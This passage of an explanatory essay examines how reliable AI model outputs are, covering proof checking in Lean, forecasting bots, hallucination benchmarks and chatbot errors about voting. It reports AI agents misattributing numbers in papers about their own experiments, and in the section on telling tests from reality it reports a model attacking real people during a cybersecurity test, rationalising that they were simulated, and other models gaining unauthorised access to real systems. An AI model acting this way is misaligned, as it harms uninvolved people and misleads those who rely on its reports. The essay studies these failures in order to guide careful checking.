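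A system can also get a correct result and report it as something else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checked the numbers in research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments against the agents' files. Most were traceable. Of the 53 that the files didn't support, six appeared nowhere in them, and the other 47 were real values from a different experiment, run or statistic. One paper gave 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method, but the value came from the baseline run used for comparison. Another presented 1.57 as a ratio, but the value came from a line that recorded a running time in seconds.

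Some of these classifications are uncertain, because an annotator who relabeled 20 of the claims gave the same label only 75 percent of the time. Still, the errors look much like failures of source monitoring in people. They are harder to catch than fabrications, because a search of the files for 0.9992 will find it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a stricter check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave it to software such as Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. If a step in a model's proof doesn't follow, the code won't compile, and the model has to try something else.

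Lean's errors come from a different source than the model's. Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which applies fixed rules and was not trained on human writing. The kernel has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. But de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that people can export a proof and check it independently, so they needn't rely on a single program.

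In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. Lean rejects steps that depend on a wrong sign, but these three manuscripts were not among the roughly 45 percent that came with Lean code.

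Shanahan suggested something like this arrangement in 2022, proposing that one way to get trustworthy reasoning was to embed a model in an algorithm that is faithful to logic. People can trust a theorem prover, Shanahan argued, because each step of its computation mirrors a valid step of logic, while a model on its own only imitates well-formed arguments. Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if it is valid, so it doesn't matter how the model came up with it.

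A reader still has to find out what the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as properly formed but won't accept any proof of it.

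A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets this condition, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of a line or two. The proof would be valid, but it would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code checks only a corollary.

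Sometimes the statement alone is very long. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. To be sure what the Lean statement means, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably leave some group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

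A proof in Lean can establish what follows from a set of axioms, but not whether Burundi is south of Rwanda, which depends on observation.

### Pictures, sensors and robots

A camera or thermometer provides something closer to observation. In the Vienna forecast example, a weather station's reading depends on the air in Vienna rather than on anything people have written about it. The reading can therefore contradict the model's output, and any error caused by a faulty thermometer won't come from the training text.

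Pictures are more complicated, because the system has to turn them into words. Shanahan gives the example of a system that reports a dog because there is a kennel in the picture. The dog did cause the pattern of light in the camera, but the word "dog" may depend on something that tends to appear alongside dogs. You could test this by covering the dog and running the system again. If it still reports a dog, its words depended on something else in the picture, and a second photograph of the same yard would not be a useful check on the report.

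Shanahan was more willing to speak of belief if a system used pictures to correct itself. Such a system would form hypotheses about an image, check them, perhaps by asking a person, and adjust the model so that it stopped making the statements that turned out to be false. Most systems of the time instead used fixed models of how text and images go together, so a mistake about one picture didn't keep them from making the same mistake about the next.

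A robot can go further, because it can act and find out what happens. Shanahan discussed SayCan, a robot system from 2022. When a user asked the robot to clean up a spill, the language model scored possible actions by how useful they would be. A separate program used the robot's sensors to estimate which actions were feasible at that moment, and the system combined the two scores. Suppose that picking up a sponge gets 0.6 for usefulness, but no sponge is in sight, so it gets 0.1 for feasibility. Picking up a paper towel gets 0.3 and 0.9. If the system multiplies the scores, the sponge gets 0.06 and the towel 0.27, so the robot takes the towel. (The numbers are invented.)

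Here the sensors do override the model, which changes what the robot does next but not what the model has learned. The next time there is a spill, the model will rate the sponge just as highly, and the sensors will have to override it again. A person who found the sponge missing would remember that it was gone. Shanahan also thought that a robot with a few simple actions in a controlled setting used language too narrowly for anyone to say that it really understood its situation. That objection weakens as robots learn to do more.

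### Forecasts

Forecasting is a good test of whether a system can reach correct conclusions about the world without repeating an answer it was trained on. A model can't copy the result of next month's election from its training text, for example, because the election hasn't happened yet.

One common way to score a forecast is to take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the event that occurred. Training a language model uses the same formula, applied to the probability the model gave to the word that the author wrote. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't. If it rains on 80 percent of such days, the average penalty is 0.50. On the same days, always saying 60 percent would average 0.59, and always saying 95 percent would average 0.64. Stating the true chance gives the lowest average penalty, however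 confident or popular the other answers are.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 percent of the time. Even so, four of the professionals scored higher than every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points.

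In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system can only repeat what people have already written, although a bot may draw on people's published forecasts.

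An event can show that a forecast was badly wrong, and its outcome doesn't depend on the forecaster's errors, but it comes too late to improve that forecast. The bot won't do better next time unless it keeps a record of its results or its developers use them to change it. A single event is also weak evidence of whether a probability was right, since something with an 80 percent chance fails to happen one time in five.

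### When the checker shares the error

Some systems have no thermometer or proof checker. A simpler method is to ask the model again or have it review its own answer. This can catch some errors but makes others worse.

Suppose a model gives the right name 92 percent of the time and a certain wrong name 8 percent of the time, because the software draws its tokens at random. If the system generates three answers and takes the majority, the error rate falls to about 2 percent. But in the earlier example about the brain, the model repeats the myth 57 percent of the time. The majority answer would then be the myth 60 percent of the time with three answers, and about 92 percent of the time with 101.

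Having a model answer repeatedly removes slips and reinforces the answer it was already most likely to give. Asking it to reason instead should help if the reasoning brings in something else it knows. But longer reasoning made almost no difference for the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

Checking with a second model works better if it makes different mistakes from the first. In its *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI describes having the model that wrote proofs for a set of research problems in mathematics go back and forth with ChatGPT, partly for verification. Two models from one company are likely to share much of their training text, and even models from different companies have learned from many of the same websites. Models used as judges can also favor their own output. Onweller and colleagues name this as a possible bias in their study, where a model decided whether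 the cited pages supported the claims. To reduce such problems, they reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate for forecasts. Let s² be the variance of one bot's error, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two bots. If n equally good bots average their forecasts, the variance of the error is

s² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

If the errors are independent, r is 0, and ten bots reduce the variance to a tenth. If r is 0.5, ten bots reduce it only to 55 percent, and 274 bots reduce it to just over 50 percent, which is about what two independent bots would achieve.

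In the Metaculus contest, the team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, while the team of the ten best trailed by 0.26. Shared errors can explain why adding bots helps little, but here the larger team did worse, so many of the added bots must have been worse than the first ten. Agreement among many models is therefore weak evidence unless somebody knows how good the models are and how they differ.

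Models now write some of the web, which makes it a less independent source for checking their claims. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a detector on pages that AI search engines had cited and classed about 16 percent of the readable ones as machine-written. Twenty-eight percent of the websites had at least one page classed this way. Detectors make mistakes, and a machine-written page may be accurate. The danger is that a chatbot guesses May 4 as a cyclist's birthday, somebody puts the date on a fan page, and another system cites that page as evidence for what was only a guess.

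Publishers are also increasingly designing pages so that AI search engines will cite them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) surveys this practice and warns that a citation does not imply that the page is credible or that it supports the claim. A system could search for whoever is behind a page, as Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers did, but it would have to avoid the mistake of the historian, whose search returned a page of results from the organization under investigation.

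### Telling a real situation from a test

A system that can act also has to judge whether it is in a test or the real world. Developers and governments test models in simulated offices and computer networks with made-up people and companies. In such a test, attacking a company may be what the testers asked for, but the same action on the open internet could harm someone.

Fiction raises a similar problem. For Searle, a text is fiction because of what its author is doing, not because of any feature of its wording. Similarly, a system can't recognize a good simulation from its contents, because what makes it a simulation is how somebody has connected the computers. But a reader who takes a novel for a report ends up with a false belief, while a system that takes real people for characters can injure them.

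In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. During the tests, the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people who had nothing to do with it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed but calls the incident serious.

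Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

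A mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. If it had one consistent degree of belief that the people were real, of the kind that Smolin and Wilder tested for, its actions should have matched its answer, unless it gave very little weight to the harm. The model may have used "they are only simulated" more as an excuse than as a conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of a problem even when a model writes in its reasoning that nothing is real.

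Models can't always rely on what they are told, either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The people running the test, normally the best source on its setup, had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set the test up wrongly and the connection was real.

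A system doesn't need to be certain to act sensibly, however. Suppose an action gains one point if the situation is a test and loses 1,000 points if real people are involved. Even a system that is 99 percent sure it is in a test should expect to lose about nine points by acting (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000), so it should stop and ask.

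## When to rely on a model's answer

A person who acts on a chatbot's answer doesn't need to be certain it is right. A voter who gets a polling place's address from a chatbot needs a rough idea, before driving there, of how often the chatbot gives wrong addresses and how much trouble a wrong one would cause. How the voter should estimate the chance of error depends on whether a chatbot is more like a thermometer, an archive or a person.

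### Thermometers, archives and speakers

People rely on a thermometer because they know roughly how it works and somebody has compared it with a more accurate one. Its maker may guarantee accuracy to within half a degree. If it reads too high, it is faulty, but it hasn't done anything morally wrong.

Some statements in an archive, such as a land registry or a newspaper's back issues, are false, but readers can usually find out who made a statement and when, and judge it accordingly.

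Relying on a speaker can also involve trusting them. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting people is different from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbors could rely on his regular habits to set their clocks. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed their trust. Another philosopher, Katherine Hawley, suggested that trusting people means relying on them to meet a commitment. A doctor who prescribes a dose has such a commitment. If the dose is wrong, the patient can demand an explanation, and the doctor may lose her license.

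A language model is a poor archive because training mixes millions of documents into one set of weights without recording what each one contributed. The model can also produce a sentence that nobody ever wrote. A system that searches and cites its sources is closer to an archive because readers can open the cited pages, though those pages often don't support the claims.

A model also falls short as a speaker. It can apologize for an error, but it has no license to lose and can't pay damages. If it declines to answer when unsure and corrects itself when given new evidence, that is a good reason to rely on it. Someone who thinks that models have beliefs might say that such a model acts as a good speaker should, but the user still has no one to hold responsible.

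In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue for rules that make people indirectly responsible for what AI systems say. Penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for an AI system, and software can't be personally liable for lies as a company's employees can. Under the proposed rules, users could trust the company behind a chatbot, much as passengers trust an airline rather than the airplane.

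Evans and colleagues also propose judging a model by whether it is truthful, meaning that it says only what is true. This standard doesn't depend on whether the model believes anything. They distinguish it from honesty, which means saying only what one believes. Testing for honesty requires finding out what the system believes, and a system that gains from a falsehood can pass the test by coming to believe it. To test for truthfulness, people need only compare the system's statements with the world, as they would with a thermometer reading.

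No system can be right every time, so the standard proposed by Evans and colleagues forbids only "negligent falsehoods," statements that AI systems of the day should have recognized as too likely to be false. A guess at an unknown cyclist's birthday would probably count as one, since even fairly small base models internally distinguish invented names from real ones. But the standard requires somebody to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could take over that role and use it for censorship.

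For someone deciding whether to believe a single answer, a model is best compared to a thermometer, which people can trust once its readings have been checked. Thomas Reid argued for believing people by default because they naturally tend to tell the truth. A model picks up some of that tendency from human writing, but it also learns from novels and myths, so the reductionists' demand for positive evidence suits it better. Before the user relies on an answer, somebody should have compared the model's answers with the facts on similar questions. A few comparisons are enough to check a thermometer's whole scale, but a model that is right about European capitals may still be wrong about cyclists.

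### Why a confident answer tells you less

People who write smoothly about kidney disease have usually studied it, because they learned the vocabulary and the facts together. But a model can write smoothly about any subject, even one it has learned little about.

Specific details can also be evidence that someone knows the answer. Suppose you ask a man in the street where the courthouse is, and 75 percent of people like him know. If he knows, he has an 80 percent chance of giving an exact street and number. If he doesn't, the chance is only 10 percent, because most people would find it awkward to invent an address. An exact address is therefore eight times as likely from someone who knows, so hearing one raises the odds that he knows from 3:1 to 24:1, or 96 percent.

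An exact address is only weak evidence that a model has learned the right one, because a model can produce an exact address as easily as a vague one and the usual training rewards guessing. In an invented example, a model gives an exact address 95 percent of the time when it has learned the right one and 80 percent of the time when it hasn't. If the odds that it has learned the right address start at 3:1, an exact answer raises them only to about 3.6:1, or from 75 to 78 percent.

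A person's tone helps you judge whether they are right, partly because people lose credibility when they are confidently wrong. But a chatbot talks to millions of people separately, and hardly any of them hear about the mistakes it made with the others. Raters in post-training may even reward a confident tone in wrong answers.

These signals still have some value. If a model often responds "I don't know", the fact that it answers a question is evidence that the answer is correct. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the model answers when it should have declined, which people can measure.

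### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in subjects including business, health, law and software. In late 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12 percent wrongly and declined or partially answered the remaining 9 percent.

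A year earlier, the best models scored only slightly above zero on the original version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the difference between the two scores. The 12 percent therefore comes from hard questions, and people who ask easier ones should see fewer errors.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate," which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is about 12 out of 21, or 57 percent. The lowest rate was 4 percent, for a version of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which nearly always declined or gave a partial answer when it didn't give the right one.

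A model's answers can be unreliable despite a low rate if the model knows very little. LFM3-1.7B came third, with a rate of 8 percent. Suppose a small model with that rate gets 5 questions in 100 right. It gives wrong answers to about 8 of the other 95, so most of its definite answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much higher rate, but only about 13 percent of its definite answers are wrong.

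The best model for a user depends on how serious an error would be. A cautious model might answer 50 questions in 100 correctly and 2 wrongly, and decline the rest. If each right answer gains one point and each wrong one loses a point, it scores 48 and Claude scores 67. If each wrong answer loses three points, it scores 44 and Claude scores 43. If each loses ten, it scores 30 and Claude scores −41. Claude therefore suits a quiz player better, while the cautious model suits someone for whom a mistake would be serious.

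Companies also measure their own models, and these figures can change with the method. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI changed this to 2 percent the same day and lowered the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. These changes took the new model's reported rate from about a third of the older model's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance. Such a figure is little help in judging an answer unless the reader knows which questions OpenAI asked and what it counted as an error.

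### Stated confidence and steady answers

These tests measure whether a model answers, but a user may also want to know how sure it is. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. The forecasting contest provides some indirect evidence of calibration, because the ten best bots probably needed sensible probabilities to come so close to the professionals. But those bots were forecasting events, and a chatbot asked for a birthday usually gives a date without a probability.

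A model can give the same correct answer every time it is asked and still change it when given misleading context, so a steady answer is a weaker sign of confidence than some people who repeat their questions take it to be. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context lowered the model's accuracy from 100 to 33.8 percent. In one case, it had always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when other AI agents in the conversation agreed on him.

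This shows that a model can give the same right answer 30 times and still change it under mild pressure. People who include their own guess in a question may get it back as the answer, so it is better to leave the guess out. The result doesn't show that steady answers are often wrong, because Xu and colleagues chose questions where the steady answer was right.

Xu and colleagues found that related questions were a better guide to how well an answer would hold up. Their score is

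S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is how often the model gets the main question right, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it gets m related questions right. Suppose a model is always right about the vice president and gets four questions about Viana's career right 90, 90, 80 and 100 percent of the time. Its score is 0.90. If it gets them right only 20, 50, 40 and 100 percent of the time, its score is 0.45. When other agents challenged Qwen3, its accuracy fell by 17.6 points for the facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for those with the lowest.

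Calculating the score requires knowing the right answers to the related questions. A user rarely knows all of them but may know one or two, perhaps from having met the person or lived in the town. If a chatbot gets those wrong, the user has a reason to doubt its other answers.

### Questions about voting

Recall tests leave out much of what a model works with in practice, such as search. Voting rules are a hard test of the whole system because they vary by state and county and change with each election. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that a voter given information for the wrong year can miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place.

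Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers, averaging about ten citations each. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into going to the polls on the wrong day.

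On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten, yet a Claude model leads the recall test. A model's rank on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to how well a product built on it will answer another kind, especially when the answer depends on finding this year's rules.

Models were also less likely to answer voting questions asked in Spanish. They refused, returned an error message or gave no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. A refusal doesn't misdirect voters, but it leaves them to find the information elsewhere. When models did answer in Spanish, Gardner reports that only 15 percent of the official sources they cited were in Spanish.

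The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, found a similar error rate in a separate test. According to its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 6 percent of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate, 6 percent were outdated and 16 percent were incomplete or unclear. Inaccurate and outdated answers together made up 12 percent, close to the 13.9 percent in the October sample. But the two groups seem to disagree about when an error matters, since ISD considered all of these answers potentially misleading, while the other researchers put only 5.9 percent in that category.

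Other tests found very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that in a study by Forum AI, nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. CyberScoop reported that the error rates of two AI tools had fallen to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But in those tests ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primaries for governor 88.9 percent of the time. An incomplete list may change how someone votes even if it contains nothing false.

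Companies can reduce such errors by relying less on the model. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a plan to show U.S. users voting rules and polling places from the nonprofit Democracy Works when they ask about them. Users then read a record that somebody maintains, which is more like consulting an archive than relying on a model's answer.

### Whether readers notice errors

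Errors do less harm if readers catch them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using an early version of ChatGPT. Eighty people judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge, such as that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, or a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

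| What participants saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The explanations were as useful as the passages on average and took less than half the time to read. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Some said they found the quotations from Wikipedia convincing, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

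ChatGPT was right about 78 percent of the claims, so participants would have done slightly better than the 74 percent they achieved if they had believed every explanation. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that their own judgment improved on ChatGPT's. They could check the explanations only against what they already knew, and many knew nothing about the subject.

Si and colleagues tried two ways to make people less likely to accept wrong explanations. They showed some participants arguments for and against the claim side by side, and showed others both the explanation and the passages. Both methods worked, but neither made people more accurate overall than the passages alone did.

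Newer models may make fewer errors than ChatGPT did in 2023. If a newer model were wrong about 2 percent of such claims instead of 22 percent, and readers still caught only 35 percent of the errors, they would miss about one error per hundred claims instead of 14. Readers are less likely to have become better at catching errors. In the 2026 experiment by Costello and colleagues, chatbots that were allowed to lie could still persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so a better model can also be convincing when it is wrong. Readers who see fewer errors also have fewer chances to learn how to recognize them.

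It is harder to say how often people check answers in ordinary life. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission has stated that consumers accept AI answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time. The New Republic traced the statement's footnote to a Forbes article headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI," so the commission was relying on a journalist's account of a company's figure. A company that counts checks by looking at chat records will miss people who check answers elsewhere, such as in a book.

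### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything would be a waste of time, and a simple calculation shows when it pays. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, d the chance that the check catches the error, and c the cost of the check. Someone who doesn't check should expect to lose p × L. Someone who does check pays c and still loses L if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is better when this is less than p × L, which means that

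c < p × L × d

If an answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and a check has a 90 percent chance of catching the error, the check is worth making at a cost of up to 9 when the error could lose 200, but only up to about 0.23 when it could lose 5.

This assumes that the check never rejects a right answer. If it rejects one right answer in fifty, and each such mistake also causes a loss of 5, the expected loss from false alarms is 0.95 × 0.02 × 5, or about 0.10. When the possible loss is 5, the check is then worth only about 0.13.

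A check that isn't independent of the answer is worth much less. If asking the same model again would catch only one error in five, that check is worth 2 rather than 9 when the possible loss is 200. The experiment with ChatGPT's explanations showed that careful reading alone is also a weak check.

People usually don't know the exact chance that an answer is wrong, but they may not need it to decide whether to check. If a check takes $1 worth of time and catches 90 percent of errors, and a mistake would cost $200, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 0.6 percent. In the October test, the chance of a misleading answer about voting was 5.9 percent. At that rate, a voter who would pay $20 to avoid losing a vote should be willing to spend about a dollar's worth of time, or a minute or two for most people, on the state or county election website.

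Someone who often asks the same kind of question can also estimate the model's error rate by checking its answers. If 5 percent of the answers were wrong, the chance of checking 60 and finding no mistakes would be less than 5 percent. Someone who finds no mistakes in 60 answers can therefore reasonably assume a lower rate and check less often. But this holds only for that subject and system, and only until the company changes the model.

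The table applies the rule to a recipe, a legal citation and a drug dose, with invented figures:

| Answer and check | Chance of error | Loss | Chance of catching the error | Worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven temperature for a cake, compared with a cookbook | 3% | $15 | 90% | $0.41 |
| Legal citation, looked up by name | 5% | $5,000 | 20% | $50 |
| Legal citation, with the decision read | 5% | $5,000 | 90% | $225 |
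| Dose of a child's medicine, compared with the label | 1% | $100,000 | 95% | $950 |

For the cake, a cookbook is a good independent source, especially one printed before chatbots existed, since a model may have written a recipe found on the web. Checking is just about worth the trouble if the book is already on the kitchen shelf. If it is in a library across town, it is better to risk spoiling the cake. A cook should be more careful with chicken, because undercooked poultry can make people seriously ill. The cook can get the safe temperature from a government food safety agency and check it with a food thermometer in the thickest part of the meat.

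A legal citation can be wrong because the case doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the lawyer's argument. Looking up the name in the court's own records catches only the first kind of error, which accounts for one in five errors in this example. To catch the second, the lawyer has to read the decision. If that takes 20 minutes at $300 an hour, it costs $100 and adds $175 to the value of the check, so it is worth doing. Another lawyer's brief is a weaker source, because that lawyer may have used a chatbot too.

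Checking the medicine dose is well worth the effort even if the chance of error is only 1 percent. The label and leaflet give the dose for the exact product the parent has, which matters because liquid medicines come in different strengths. If the parent tells the chatbot the wrong strength, it can calculate correctly and still give the wrong number of milliliters. A pharmacist can also take account of the child's other medicines or a kidney problem, which the label can't do, and is professionally responsible for the answer, unlike the chatbot.
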